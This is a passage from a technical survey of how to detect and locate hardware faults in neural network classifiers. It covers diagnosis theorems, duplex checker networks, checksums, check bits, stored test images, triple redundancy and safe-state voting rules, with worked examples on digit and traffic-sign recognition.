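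The same argument applies to classes. If the channels are identical, the valid pairs include (Stop, Stop) and (Yield, Yield). The pair (Yield, Stop) is one change away from both. A rule that always chooses Stop for this pair fails if the error is in the second channel, and a rule that always chooses Yield fails if it is in the first. Comparing more detailed outputs does not solve this problem. If one copy is 0110 and the other is 0010, the comparison shows that the second bit differs, but not which copy is correct.

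The problem is the copying itself rather than a shortage of extra bits. Storing four bits twice takes eight bits and corrects nothing, while Hamming's code stores four bits in only seven and corrects any single flip. Three of the seven are check bits, chosen so that each of these overlapping groups contains an even number of 1s:

- positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- positions 4, 5, 6 and 7

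In Hamming's example, a flip in position 5 turns 0111100 into 0111000. The top and bottom groups now each have an odd number of 1s, while the middle group still has an even number. Position 5 is the only position in both the top and bottom groups but not in the middle one, so the system can locate the flip and reverse it.

Codes of this kind protect stored weights because the system can calculate the check bits while the weights are still correct. Nobody can calculate check bits for the class of a new image, because the correct class is what the network has to find out.

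### Why two units cannot always diagnose each other

Two working computers can do more than two stored copies, because each can test the other, for example by giving it a problem with a known answer. Preparata, Metze and Chien (1966), in *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*, proved that this is still not enough. Their report, which became a journal article in 1967, considers *n* units that test one another. A test returns 0 if it finds the other unit healthy and 1 if it finds it faulty. For the results always to identify every faulty unit when up to *t* of them are faulty, the system needs

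*n* ≥ 2*t* + 1

Locating one faulty unit therefore takes at least three units, and locating two takes at least five.

The theorem makes the following assumptions:

- A healthy unit always tests correctly.
- A faulty unit's tests may return anything.
- At most *t* units are faulty.

*A Survey of Comparison-Based System-Level Diagnosis* (Duarte, Ziwich and Albini, 2011) adds that each unit does not change between healthy and faulty during the diagnosis, and that something outside the system interprets the results.

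For two units, A and B, with one of them faulty, the possible results are:

| Faulty unit | A's test of B | B's test of A |
|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| A | 0 or 1 | 1 |

If both tests return 1, either unit could be the faulty one. The general proof divides 2*t* units into two equal groups, one healthy and one faulty. Healthy units pass one another and fail all the faulty ones. The faulty units might also pass one another and fail all the healthy ones. Swapping the two groups would then give the same results.

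Adding one more unit removes this symmetry. With 2*t* + 1 units, at least *t* + 1 are healthy, and they all pass one another. Any group of *t* + 1 units that all pass one another must be healthy, because it is too large to contain only faulty units, and a healthy member would have failed any faulty one. This group's tests then identify all the faulty units.

Butler gives an example with four processors and two faults. The two healthy processors signal that a spacecraft should release its parachute, and the two faulty ones signal that it should not. The vote is tied, so the system could easily select the wrong answer. Under the theorem, it would need a fifth processor to be sure of identifying both faulty ones.

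The theorem describes the worst case, but two units that test each other can sometimes locate a fault. Suppose A's test of B returns 1, B's test of A returns 0, and no more than one unit is faulty. The faulty unit must be B, because if A were faulty, a healthy B would have returned 1. Comparing outputs can never locate the fault this way, because a difference between A's output and B's is equal evidence against both channels.

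Later researchers changed the assumptions, sometimes reducing the number of units needed for several faults. The survey by Duarte and colleagues covers these models, which it names after their inventors or their initials:

| Model | Distinctive assumption | Units needed for one fault | Units needed for two faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMC (1967) | A faulty unit's tests may return anything | 3 | 5 |
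| BGM (1976) | A faulty unit always fails a test by another faulty unit | 3 | 4 |
| Malek (1980) | A reliable observer compares outputs, and a faulty unit's output never matches any other | 3 | 4 |
| MM (1981) | The units themselves compare one another's outputs | 4 | 5 |

None of these models can identify the faulty unit when there are only two. Malek's model also assumes that healthy units always produce identical outputs, but a main network and a smaller checker can produce different outputs even when both are healthy.

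If two channels ran identical copies of a network and a designer could rule out faults in one, a mismatch would show that the other was faulty. Li and colleagues suggest giving the checker stronger hardware protection, which is practical because the checker is small. But the checker is not a copy of the main network, so even if it were perfectly protected, a disagreement could mean either that the main network's channel is faulty or that there is no fault.

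### What a difference in accuracy adds

The proofs treat the two channels as interchangeable. In practice, the main network is usually more accurate than the checker, so its output is more likely to be right when no fault has occurred. How much more likely depends on both networks' accuracy and how often they disagree.

Doran and Reif measured this in a small experiment on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. They used networks whose weights and activations had one or two bits. The most accurate, a convolutional network, classified 99.61% of the test images correctly and took 1,161 microseconds per image. The least accurate, a fully connected network, classified 98.40% correctly and took 8 microseconds per image. The two resemble a main network and a checker, although the smaller one was not trained to imitate the larger.

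Per 10,000 images, both networks were right on 9,824 and they disagreed on 154. The more accurate network was right on 9,961, so it alone was right on 9,961 − 9,824 = 137. The less accurate network was right on 9,840, so it alone was right on 9,840 − 9,824 = 16. Neither was right on the one remaining disagreement.

The same subtraction gives the results for other pairs:

| Accuracy of the two networks | Disagreements per 10,000 images | Only the more accurate network right | Only the less accurate network right | Neither right |
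|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.61% and 98.40% | 154 | 137 (89%) | 16 | 1 |
| 99.61% and 99.51% | 37 | 23 (62%) | 13 | 1 |
| 99.58% and 99.51% | 46 | 25 (54%) | 18 | 3 |
| 99.61% and 99.58% | 30 | 15 (50%) | 12 | 3 |
| 98.49% and 98.40% | 73 | 34 (47%) | 25 | 14 |

In every pair that Doran and Reif studied, the weaker network was right on some images that the better one got wrong. The system would therefore have lost some correct answers if it had always followed the better network.

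The more accurate network's lead in a disagreement always equals the difference in overall accuracy. For the first pair, 137 − 16 = 121, and 9,961 − 9,840 is also 121. If the accuracies are *a* and *b*, the networks disagree on a share *d* of images, and neither is right on a share *e*, the better network alone is right on

(*d* − *e* + *a* − *b*) / 2

When two networks disagree, the more accurate one is much more likely to be right if the gap in accuracy is large and disagreements are few. If the networks are equally accurate, each is right equally often when they disagree, however accurate they both are.

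For networks with similar accuracy, the test is too small even to show which is better. In the third pair, one network was right when the other was wrong 25 times, and the reverse happened 18 times. Tossing a fair coin 43 times would produce a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time.

Copies of one network at different precisions often have nearly equal accuracy even though some of their answers differ. In *Before the Flip*, Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) compressed the weights of a network that answers questions about images to 4 bits each. This changed 265 of 9,000 answers but barely affected accuracy. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) reports that compression turns right answers into wrong ones about as often as it turns wrong answers into right ones. So when such a copy disagrees with the original, the original's higher precision is little reason to prefer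 its answer.

### How rarely a disagreement comes from a fault

Accuracy concerns which output is right when the hardware is healthy. Whether a disagreement comes from a hardware fault depends mainly on how rare faults are. Let *p* be the probability that a fault changes the main network's output on a given image, *c* the fault coverage, and *d* the share of fault-free images on which the networks disagree. The probability that a disagreement comes from such a fault is

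*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

In the traffic-sign experiment by Li and colleagues, the networks disagreed on 1.25% of fault-free images, and coverage was about 98%. Suppose a fault changes the output once in a million inferences (runs of the network on one image). Those million inferences would produce about 12,500 disagreements without a fault and 0.98 caused by a fault, so only about 1 disagreement in 12,800 would come from a fault.

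A disagreement is still evidence of a fault, because it makes one about 78 times more likely (0.98 / 0.0125 ≈ 78). But faults are so rare to begin with that the probability of one after a disagreement remains below 0.01%.

One harmful fault per million inferences is also far too many for a car. At 40 images a second, a harmful fault would occur about every seven hours. If harmful faults occurred at the 10 FIT limit for road vehicles, only about 1 disagreement in 180 billion would come from a fault.

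The result is worse for harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, the networks disagreed on 24.18% of fault-free images and coverage was 74.33%. At one harmful fault per million inferences, only about 1 disagreement in 325,000 would come from a fault.

At that fault rate, faults would cause half of all disagreements only if healthy networks disagreed on about one image in a million. Even the traffic-sign networks disagreed on 12,500 times as many. Identical copies avoid this problem because *d* is zero, so every disagreement comes from a fault, however rare faults are.

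These figures treat every inference separately and count only faults in the main network's channel. A persistent fault can cause many disagreements in a row, so a sudden run of them is much stronger evidence of a fault than a single one. Healthy networks often disagree about faded signs but rarely about clear ones, so a disagreement about a clear sign is stronger evidence of a fault than the average disagreement.

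### Following the better network

In the first digit pair, the main network was more accurate than the checker and was right in 89% of their disagreements. Following the main network whenever the two disagree would make the pair exactly as accurate as that network alone, at 99.61%, because their outputs are the same in all other cases. The pair would still be wrong on the 16 images on which only the checker was right.

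Under this rule, the system would also use every wrong output caused by a fault in the main network's channel, even if the comparison detected 98% of them. DeepDyve avoids this by rerunning the main network, and it uses the checker only to decide when to do so. Li and colleagues point out that a fault in the checker therefore leaves accuracy unchanged, though it may cause delays.

With the digit networks, always following the checker would increase mispredictions from 0.39% to 1.60% of images, or by 12,100 per million. If one inference in a million had a harmful fault in the main network's channel, this policy would avoid about one fault-caused error per million inferences but add 12,100 mispredictions.

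Which output to trust depends on whether a fault has occurred, and a disagreement does not show that. The main network is more likely to be right if there is no fault, but a fault is more likely to have affected the main network than the checker, because the main network is larger. For traffic signs, the DeepDyve formula gives a best width of α = 0.15, at which the checker has about 2% as many weights as the main network. If bit flips strike stored weights at random and both networks use the same number format, about 98% of the flips hit the main network.

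Accuracy figures are measured on hardware without faults, and a persistent fault can make the main network less accurate than the checker. The 13-bit attack on ResNet-18 cut its accuracy to 0.1%, so even a poor checker would have been much more accurate. For the digit networks, the checker would be the better one to follow once faults corrupted more than about 1.2% of the main network's outputs.

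A system could also choose which network to follow based on the two classes they output. Suppose that in past tests the main network output 80 km/h and the checker 30 km/h on 20 images, and the checker was right on 14 of them and the main network on 6. Following the checker for that pair would correct 14 errors and introduce 6. This could make the combined system more accurate than either network, provided the pattern holds for new images. But if the tests were fault-free, the pattern shows only which network tends to mispredict for that pair, not whether a particular disagreement comes from a fault.

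### Following the more confident network

Unlike overall accuracy, a network's scores provide evidence about the individual image. A network that gives Stop 95% and Yield 5% is usually more reliable than one that gives Yield 52% and Stop 48%. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* found that the gap between the two highest probabilities was larger on average for correct answers than for wrong ones.

Doran and Reif added the scores of two convolutional networks and chose the digit with the highest total. If both networks give their highest score to the same digit, that digit also has the highest total, so adding the scores can change the result only when the networks disagree. For the networks with accuracies of 99.58% and 99.51%, adding the scores raised accuracy to 99.63%, or 9,963 images. Both networks were right on 9,933 of those images, so the highest total was right in 30 of the 46 disagreements.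 Always following the more accurate network would have been right in 25.

Adding the two networks' scores also beat the better network alone in the other two convolutional pairs, by two and five images per 10,000. These are small gains on an easy task, and they could be partly due to chance. The researchers could not try the method with the fully connected networks because those output a digit but no usable scores. It therefore could not have helped with the 154 disagreements in the first pair.

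They also trained pairs of identically designed networks on separate halves of the training images and added their scores. These pairs reached between 99.50% and 99.57%, slightly below single networks of the same design trained on all the images.

When two networks disagree, their confidence is often low, which limits how much confidence scores can help show which is right. *One Model, Two Precisions*, a 2026 study of disagreement between compressed copies, builds on an earlier finding that 4-bit compression mainly reduces confidence on inputs the full network was already unsure about. If both networks are close to 50%, a small difference in their confidence is weak evidence of which is right. The disagreement may be more useful as a warning that the input is difficult and that either answer could be wrong.

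Confidence is also hard to compare between networks because it depends on the scale of their scores. In the earlier distillation example, dividing both scores by four reduced the probability of Stop from 75% to 57%, but Stop still came first. One network can therefore look more confident than another without being more accurate. Designers can use test images to adjust the scales so that answers given 75% confidence are right about 75% of the time, but this may not hold at night or in snow.

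A hardware fault can make a network wrong and extremely confident. Suppose the checker gives a Stop sign a 68% probability of Stop, while a small fault changes the main network's scores to 5.0 for Stop and 5.6 for Yield. The main network then gives Yield a 65% probability, so choosing the more confident network's output correctly gives Stop. If a larger fault raises the Yield score to 25.6 instead, the main network gives Yield more than 99.9999%, and the same rule selects the faulty output. Adding the two networks' scores would also fail, because the corrupted score would outweigh the others.

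Networks can also assign high confidence to inputs they have never learned to recognise. Doran and Reif note that most classifiers have no "don't know" output, so they assign every input to one of their classes. If neither network has learned to recognise level-crossing signs, the main network might classify one as Yield with 90% confidence and the checker might classify it as Stop with 70%. Both outputs are wrong, so choosing the more confident one would still give a wrong answer.

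A system can instead treat an output as uncertain if the gap between its two highest scores is below a threshold. When Doran and Reif tried this, it slightly reduced the number of wrong digits but made more results uncertain. The threshold needed to reduce the number of wrong digits to one differed for every version of the convolutional network, so a designer would have to set it separately for the main network and the checker.

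## Evidence that can settle which network is wrong

When two networks disagree, their outputs rarely show which one is wrong, so the system needs more evidence. The easiest way to get it is to run the main network a second time.

### Running the main network again

After a disagreement, DeepDyve runs the main network again on the same image and accepts the new output, even if the checker still disagrees with it. Suppose the image shows a Stop sign. The result depends on the cause of the disagreement:

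| Cause | Main network, first run | Checker | Main network, second run | Accepted output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transient fault in the main network's channel | Yield | Stop | Stop | Correct |
| Fault in the checker's channel | Stop | Yield | Stop | Correct |
| Flipped bit in one of the main network's stored weights | Yield | Stop | Yield | Wrong |
| No fault, but the healthy networks disagree | Stop or Yield | The other class | Same as the first run | Correct only if the main network was right |

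Repeating the main network's calculation corrects a transient error but not a corrupted weight. If the fault is in the checker, the rerun only delays the output. If both networks are healthy but disagree, the rerun returns the main network's original answer, whether or not it is correct.

The rule usually gives the same result as a majority vote among the three outputs. The main network's first output and the checker's output differ, so if the second run matches either of them, it forms a majority. The results differ only when the second run matches neither. For example, suppose the main network first classifies a faded sign as a speed limit because of a transient fault, the checker classifies it as Stop, and the main network's second run classifies it as Yield. A vote would have no winner, but DeepDyve accepts Yield. This is reasonable because faults are rare, so the second run probably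 had none.

Li and colleagues assume that the same transient fault does not affect two consecutive runs. This is safe for random faults: if one inference in a million has a harmful fault, the rerun also has about a one-in-a-million chance of having one. For deliberate attacks, they point out that Rowhammer, which flips bits by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows of memory, takes several minutes to prepare. But the attacker does not need to repeat the attack, because the bit stays flipped until the system writes the correct value back.

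The DeepDyve experiments do not show how often a rerun corrects an error. The coverage reported for the random-fault trials counts only detected errors. In those trials, the researchers flipped bits in the stored network, so a rerun that read the same stored weights would have repeated many of the errors.

Flipped weights also accumulate. *Safe-NEureka* cites an estimate of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ upsets per bit per day for memory in low Earth orbit. DeepDyve's main network for CIFAR-10 has 58 million 8-bit weights, or about 466 million bits. At that rate, one bit would flip roughly every four days without error correction.

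Reloading the weights from protected storage before the rerun would correct these errors. Cano-Páez and colleagues recommend this after their detector raises an alarm. Reloading would not help with a permanent defect in an arithmetic circuit. It also takes time, and in *NAPER*, a system that restored damaged weights from disk missed some of its deadlines.

Even a plain rerun can be too slow. Li and colleagues put the throughput loss at about 1% for traffic signs, but this is an average over all images. If the main network takes 30 milliseconds and a new frame arrives every 40, one run finishes in time but a second does not. A persistent fault in the checker could cause a rerun on nearly every frame and almost halve the throughput.

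DeepDyve runs the main network a second time and discards the first output, but comparing the two outputs would provide useful evidence. Healthy hardware gives the same output every time if it does the arithmetic in the same order, so a change shows that a transient fault disturbed one of the runs. The system could also rerun the checker, which takes little computation, to look for a transient fault there. If neither network's output changes, the likely explanations are a persistent fault or an ordinary disagreement. Distinguishing between them requires checking each channel separately.

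### Checking the stored weights

Stored weights stay the same from one image to the next, so the system can calculate check values for them before any fault occurs. *NAPER* does this for two networks with the same architecture and separately trained weights. The system normally averages their outputs. Besides the stored sums described earlier, it keeps a checksum for each layer of each network, which is the total of all the weights in that layer. A layer with three weights might look like this:

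| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Checksum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 3 | −2 | 70 | 71 |
| Network B | 5 | 4 | −6 | 3 |
| Stored sum | 8 | 2 | 64 | |

As in the earlier example, a flip in bit 6 turns network A's first weight from 3 into 67, and the first pair adds up to 72 instead of 8. To find out which network contains the fault, the system calculates both checksums. Network A's weights add up to 135 instead of 71, while network B's still add up to 3, so the fault is in network A. Subtracting network B's weight, 5, from the stored sum, 8, restores the lost value of 3.

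If the flip had instead changed the stored sum from 8 to 72, both checksums would still match. The system would then treat the sum as wrong and recalculate it from the two weights.

While one network is damaged, the system uses only the other's output and repairs the damaged network in the time left over before the next deadline.

The repair works only if the faults in a given layer are all in one network or all in the stored sums. If both networks have a flip in the same pair of weights, one stored sum cannot restore two unknown values. A simple total can also miss errors that cancel out. If bit 6 flips in both the 3 and the 70, they become 67 and 6, and network A's checksum is still 71. The pairs no longer match their stored sums, but both networks still pass their checksums, so the system would treat the stored sums as faulty and overwrite them with wrong ones. A stronger checksum that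 depends on the position of each bit would make this much less likely.

The *NAPER* experiments compared *NAPER* with triple redundancy on a Jetson Nano, a small NVIDIA computer. *NAPER* was about 40% faster, with or without bit flips, and 4.2 percentage points more accurate on average at the shortest deadlines. With a deadline of 200 milliseconds on CIFAR-100, an unprotected network reached nearly 75% accuracy, *NAPER* about 74% and triple redundancy about 67%. *NAPER* used 201% extra memory and triple redundancy used 200%.

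Accuracy improves for two reasons. Averaging the outputs of two different networks corrects some mispredictions, whereas three identical copies all make the same ones. The faster check also leaves time to run a larger network before the deadline.

The speed comparison is less fair, because triple redundancy also protects against errors in the arithmetic and *NAPER* does not. On one small network, a version of triple redundancy that checked only the stored weights took 80% as long as the full version, compared with about 50% for *NAPER*. The system that used only checksums and a copy on disk also took about 50%. It needed less than 2% extra memory, but it had the accuracy of a single network and recovered more slowly.

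The paired sums require two networks with the same number of weights, so they would not work with a main network and a narrower checker. Such a system could instead store separate checksums for each network, recalculate them after a disagreement, and reload any layer that failed the check.

### Hiding the check bits in the weights

Recalculating a checksum requires reading every weight again. *SANAI* describes a circuit that instead checks weights as the accelerator loads them, using check bits hidden in the weights.

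The circuit handles sixteen 8-bit weights at a time. It protects the top seven bits of each, 112 bits in total. The 14 check bits replace the lowest bit in 14 of the weights, which changes each of those weights by at most one step. Storing the check bits separately would take 14 extra bits for every 128, or about 11% more memory.

Any two valid strings differ in at least five positions, so one to four flips among these 126 bits always produce an invalid string, which the circuit detects. This includes a single flip in a sign bit. The circuit adds 0.41% to the accelerator's area and 0.63% to its dynamic power, and does not slow it down. As with the stored sums, a difficult image cannot cause a false alarm.

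The circuit raises an alarm but leaves the correction to software. The researchers considered a circuit that would also correct errors, but it needed a 140-kilobyte buffer, as large as the test network's whole weight file. In 44% to 47% of blocks with more errors than the code could repair, it also changed the weights to other wrong values without raising an alarm.

The software uses a stronger code for the highest bits of the layers where bit flips do the most damage, and hides the check bits in less sensitive layers. In 20 trials on a small language model, with 1 to 100 bit flips, it detected and corrected every attack and raised no false alarms. Image classifiers mostly stayed within one or two percentage points of their normal accuracy even when 12% of the bits in the protected layers were flipped.

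That last result assumes that the layers holding the check bits remain intact. When flips also affected those layers at the same rate, ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from about 95% to 89.3%, compared with 10.8% without protection. A flip rate of 12% is also far higher than radiation would cause, and better represents memory running at too low a voltage.

If a weight fails its check, the fault is in that channel. If all the weights pass, the arithmetic could still be faulty.

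### Testing a channel with images it should recognise

A system can also test the arithmetic by running the network on stored images whose fault-free outputs it has already recorded. DOC, a two-phase method from Turco and colleagues, uses such images to find faults that a simpler check misses.

In the first phase, DOC adds up the outputs of each convolutional layer and stops the run if a layer's total is more than six standard deviations above the mean. The mean and standard deviation are those of the layer with the largest sums in fault-free runs. This check detects a flip in the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight, which usually produces an enormous value.

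The second phase starts only if the two highest class scores are close, because that is when smaller errors are most likely to change the output. The system then runs the stored images through the network. If the network's class for any image differs from its recorded class, the system treats the original output as unsafe.

The researchers chose the images by injecting faults and recording which images each fault caused the network to misclassify. They repeatedly picked the image that revealed the most faults not yet covered by the others. In the final test, they used ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with permanent faults in its weights. The table shows the results, with the extra computation for the stored images averaged over all inputs:

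| Stored images | Fault-caused wrong outputs detected | Harmful faults detected | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (first phase only) | 98.53% | 17.22% | 0% |
| 1 | 99.11% | 51.32% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 99.62% | 86.75% | 28% |
| 21 | 99.67% | 92.50% | 116% |

The first two columns of results differ so much because a few faults cause most of the wrong outputs. A flip in the top exponent bit can make the output wrong for almost every image, while a less severe fault may change the class of only a few. The first phase finds the most destructive faults but misses more than four-fifths of the harmful faults.

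Turco and colleagues describe the amount of computation as moderate, but with 21 images the test takes more computation than running the whole network twice. Scores were close on about 5.5% of inputs, and each of those required 21 extra runs. With five images, the test detects nearly as many faults using a quarter of the extra computation, although an input that triggers it still takes six times as long as usual.

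False alarms are rare. In runs with a fault, the first phase stopped 1.04% of inferences even though the class was still correct. The researchers consider the first phase's false alarms in fault-free runs negligible. The stored images cannot cause a false alarm on fault-free hardware, because the network should always reproduce the recorded outputs.

A duplex system could run the stored images after a disagreement instead of after a close score. Running five stored images each time would add about 6% to the computation for the traffic-sign networks, which disagree on 1.25% of fault-free images, and 42% for the CIFAR-10 networks, which disagree on 8.38%. The system could also limit the test to once a minute, since a later test would still detect a persistent fault, but it might use some wrong outputs before finding the fault.

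Rerunning the original image complements the test with stored images because it can reveal a transient fault that disturbed the original run and has since gone, which the stored images cannot.

### Looking for signs of a fault in the scores

ESupNNet, the small supervising network from Cano-Páez and colleagues, checks whether the main network's class scores look like those of a network with a corrupted weight, so it needs no extra run of the main network. It detected 91% to 95% of errors caused by faults and raised false alarms on 3% to 12% of correctly classified images, while adding about 1% or less to the number of parameters.

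An alarm points to the main network's channel, since the detector never reads the checker's scores. But an alarm is much weaker evidence than a failed checksum. For one of the CIFAR-10 networks, the false-alarm rate was 7.15%, which would mean almost three false alarms a second at 40 images a second.

The alarm is more useful when combined with a disagreement. On CIFAR-10, a disagreement in DeepDyve makes a fault about 9 times more likely. This detector caught 93.72% of errors, and its alarm makes a fault about 13 times more likely. If the two were independent, together they would make a fault about 119 times more likely. But with one harmful fault per million inferences, a fault would be the cause only about once in every 8,400 times that both occurred.

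Even this estimate is probably too favourable. Both the checker and the detector are likely to raise false alarms on borderline images, so they are not independent. The detection and false-alarm rates, like the detector's training data, also come only from images that the healthy network classified correctly. A snow-covered Stop sign that a healthy network mistakes for Yield might therefore cause a false alarm.

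The designer can raise the detector's threshold to reduce false alarms, but the detector will then miss more faults. It may be more practical to use the detector to decide when to run a slower but conclusive test, such as a checksum.

### Adding a third channel

Adding a third channel lets a system locate a fault by majority vote when comparing two channels cannot. If three identical copies of a network output Stop, Yield and Stop, the system accepts Stop and treats the second copy as faulty.

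Voting can also be applied to individual weights. Soroush, Shirazi and Raji (2025), in *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI*, store three copies of a weight and use the majority value. If the copies are 3, 67 and 3, the network uses 3. Storing three copies of every weight would increase the memory needed by 200%, so they do this only for the weights that matter most to the output.

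Layer-wise relevance propagation can identify the weights that matter most to a network's output. It works backwards from the output and divides the credit for it among the neurons and weights that contributed. In one test on handwritten digits, storing three copies of the most relevant 1% of weights limited the loss of accuracy to about 2%, whereas storing three copies of the largest 1% let accuracy fall below 30%. Keeping the loss within 5% took about 1% extra memory when the weights were chosen by relevance and 21% when they were chosen by size.

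The results may overstate how well the method handles faults across the whole network. Soroush and colleagues describe injecting faults into the same weights that the method protects. The other 99% of the weights have no second copy from which to correct a flipped exponent bit.

Tripling the calculations adds more overhead than tripling the weights. *Safe-NEureka* cites an accelerator with three units that can either do separate tasks or all repeat the same one. Repeating the same task increased the time by 198% and the energy by 205%. A system could avoid most of this overhead by starting the third channel only after the first two disagree, but the answer would then arrive later.

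Three channels can also give three different answers. With identical copies, this requires at least two faults. Voting on each bit separately can sometimes still recover a weight. If the copies of 3 have become 67 and 2, no two values match:

| Copy | Value | Binary |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 00000011 |
| Second | 67 | 01000011 |
| Third | 2 | 00000010 |
| Majority for each bit | 3 | 00000011 |

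This works because the two flips are in different positions. The method fails for class labels, because combining the bits of Stop, Yield and Speed limit would produce a meaningless result.

If the three networks have different weights, they can give three different answers even when none of them is faulty. The system then has to use the answer from the network considered most reliable, add up the networks' scores, or treat the image as unresolved and slow down or stop.

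Voting among different networks can correct a misprediction that identical copies would all make, but it can also lower accuracy if some of the networks are weaker. Suppose a sign can only be Stop or Yield, and a main network that is right 98% of the time votes with two smaller ones that are each right 85% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right on 97.2% of images, which is less than the main network alone. If the smaller networks are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right on 98.6%. Networks trained on the same data often share mistakes, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

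### Repeating the work until two copies agree

*Safe-NEureka* describes an accelerator that can recover from a mismatch without identifying which copy is wrong. In its redundant mode, the two halves of the accelerator calculate the same small block of outputs, one clock cycle apart, and a circuit compares the results before writing them to memory. If they differ, the accelerator discards both and repeats the block. A second set of loop counters stays at the start of the block until the results match, so the accelerator can return there immediately.

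For a simple layer with 64 input channels, the retry takes 150 clock cycles, or 0.3 microseconds at 500 MHz. Restarting the whole job would take much longer. In a simulation with increasing fault rates, the accelerator's speed halved at about 2,000 faults a second when it restarted the job, and at about a million when it repeated only the affected block.

The design has three copies of the controller, which directs the calculations, and takes a majority vote of their outputs. This is practical because the controller is small enough that all three copies together take up only about 10% of the accelerator's area. The design also protects memory and data transfers with error-correcting codes.

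The researchers injected 100,000 faults in each test. Protection reduced the share of faults that led to a wrong result from 6.5%–7.6% to 0.20%–0.25%, a reduction of about 96%. The accelerator corrected every error it detected, and most of the remaining failures came from faults in the voting or error-correction circuits.

The redundant mode reduced throughput by 48% and energy efficiency by 53% on a typical convolutional layer. Across the three layer types tested, it used 88% to 123% more energy than the original accelerator. The design increased the accelerator's area by 15%. When the two halves work separately, throughput is 5% lower than the original accelerator's, so a satellite could use the redundant mode for avoiding collisions and the faster mode for sorting photographs.

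Both halves receive the same weights, so comparing their results does not detect a weight that is already wrong when it reaches them. A permanent defect in one half could make the results differ on every attempt, so the system needs a limit on retries.

### What the evidence is about

The methods differ in the question each can answer about the hardware:

| Method | Question it can answer | Faults it can miss |
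|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the main network and comparing its outputs | Did a transient fault disturb one of the runs? | Persistent faults |
| Checksums, as in *NAPER* | Which network's stored weights have changed? | Arithmetic faults and flips that cancel out |
| Hidden check bits, as in *SANAI* | Has a weight changed by the time the accelerator loads it? | Arithmetic faults |
| Stored test images, as in DOC | Does this channel still produce its recorded outputs? | Transient faults that have gone, and faults that leave the test outputs unchanged |
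| A supervising network, as in ESupNNet | Do these scores look like those of a damaged network? | Faults that produce normal-looking scores |
| Three identical copies | Which copy differs from the other two? | Faults that affect two or more copies in the same way |
| Comparison and retry, as in *Safe-NEureka* | Do both copies now give the same result? | Errors in weights that both copies receive |

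The answers to these questions can reveal a hardware fault, but they don't show whether a network on healthy hardware has read the road sign correctly. Suppose the main network outputs Yield for the snow-covered Stop sign and the checker outputs Stop. Both networks repeat their answers when rerun, all the checksums match, and both channels pass the test with stored images. The system can then be fairly confident that the hardware is healthy, but the main network is still wrong. If the sign were a faded Yield sign that the checker mistook for Stop, every one of those tests could give the same result, and the main network would be right.

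## What the system does when it cannot tell

Some disagreements remain unresolved or would take too long to resolve. The system still has to act, and its options depend on whether it can stop without causing harm.

### Systems that can stop and systems that cannot

A stationary train is usually in a safe state, meaning one in which the system causes no harm, and railway equipment already relies on this. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025) describes components that exchange messages in every cycle. If one sends nothing for many cycles in a row, the system treats it as faulty and enters a safe state. A network that withholds doubtful outputs fits this scheme well. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so it needs another way to continue when a network gives no usable output.

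A car can often stop safely, but *The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) gives a railway crossing and the fast lane of a motorway as places where stopping is dangerous.

Engineers call a system fail-silent if it stops producing outputs after a fault, and fail-operational if it keeps working. Two channels and a comparator are enough for a fail-silent system, because the comparator can block both outputs without identifying the wrong one. A fail-operational system needs something else that can take over.

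Suppose the main network outputs Yield and the checker outputs Stop. The system could respond in any of these ways:

| Response | What the car does | What the response requires |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the output | Slows down and looks up the junction on its map | A system that can manage briefly without the network |
| Take the more cautious answer | Stops at the junction | A clear order of caution among the outputs |
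| Hand over to a simpler function | Brakes automatically or alerts the driver | A function that is safe in the current situation |
| Switch to a second pair | Uses another main network and checker on separate hardware | Twice the hardware, and a fault that affects only one pair |

The more cautious answer is not always obvious. If one network outputs a speed limit of 30 km/h and the other 80 km/h, the lower limit is usually safer, but neither "turn left" nor "turn right" is more cautious than the other.

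### Two meanings of "two out of two"

Safety engineers often abbreviate voting rules, writing "2oo2" for "two out of two", but they use the abbreviation in opposite ways. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) uses it to mean that both channels must agree before the system accepts their result and proceeds. Otherwise, the system takes the safe option.

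IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, instead names an arrangement by how many channels must call for the safety action, such as stopping a machine. *SafeDSE* notes that when both channels must agree for the machine to keep running, the standard calls the arrangement 1oo2, because either channel can stop the machine. In a 2oo2 arrangement, the machine stops only if both channels call for it.

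The difference matters a great deal. Suppose each channel misses 1% of obstacles and reports a non-existent obstacle on 2% of clear images, and the channels' errors are independent:

| Rule | Obstacles missed | Clear images that cause a stop |
|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 1% | 2% |
| Both must agree to proceed | 0.01% | 3.96% |
| Both must agree to stop | 1.99% | 0.04% |

A designer who confused the two meanings could build a system that misses about 200 times as many obstacles as intended.

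### When caution is worth the cost

Suppose only one network warns of a hazard. Let *q* be the probability that the warning is right, *H* the cost of a missed hazard, and *S* the cost of a needless stop. Ignoring the warning costs *qH* on average, and stopping costs (1 − *q*)*S*. Stopping is therefore the better choice if

*H*/*S* > (1 − *q*)/*q*

Doran and Reif's digit experiment can provide an illustrative value of *q*. In 153 disagreements, exactly one of the two networks was right, and in 16 of those the less accurate network was right. If these had been disputes in which only the checker warned of a hazard, *q* would be 16/153, or about 10%. The threshold would then be 137/16, so stopping would be better if a missed hazard is more than about 9 times as bad as a needless stop.

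The earlier Stop and Yield example gave a missed Stop sign an impact of 100 and an unnecessary halt an impact of 1. With those values, the system should stop even though the checker's warning is wrong almost nine times out of ten. If the warning came from the main network instead, the threshold would be only 16/137, or about 0.12.

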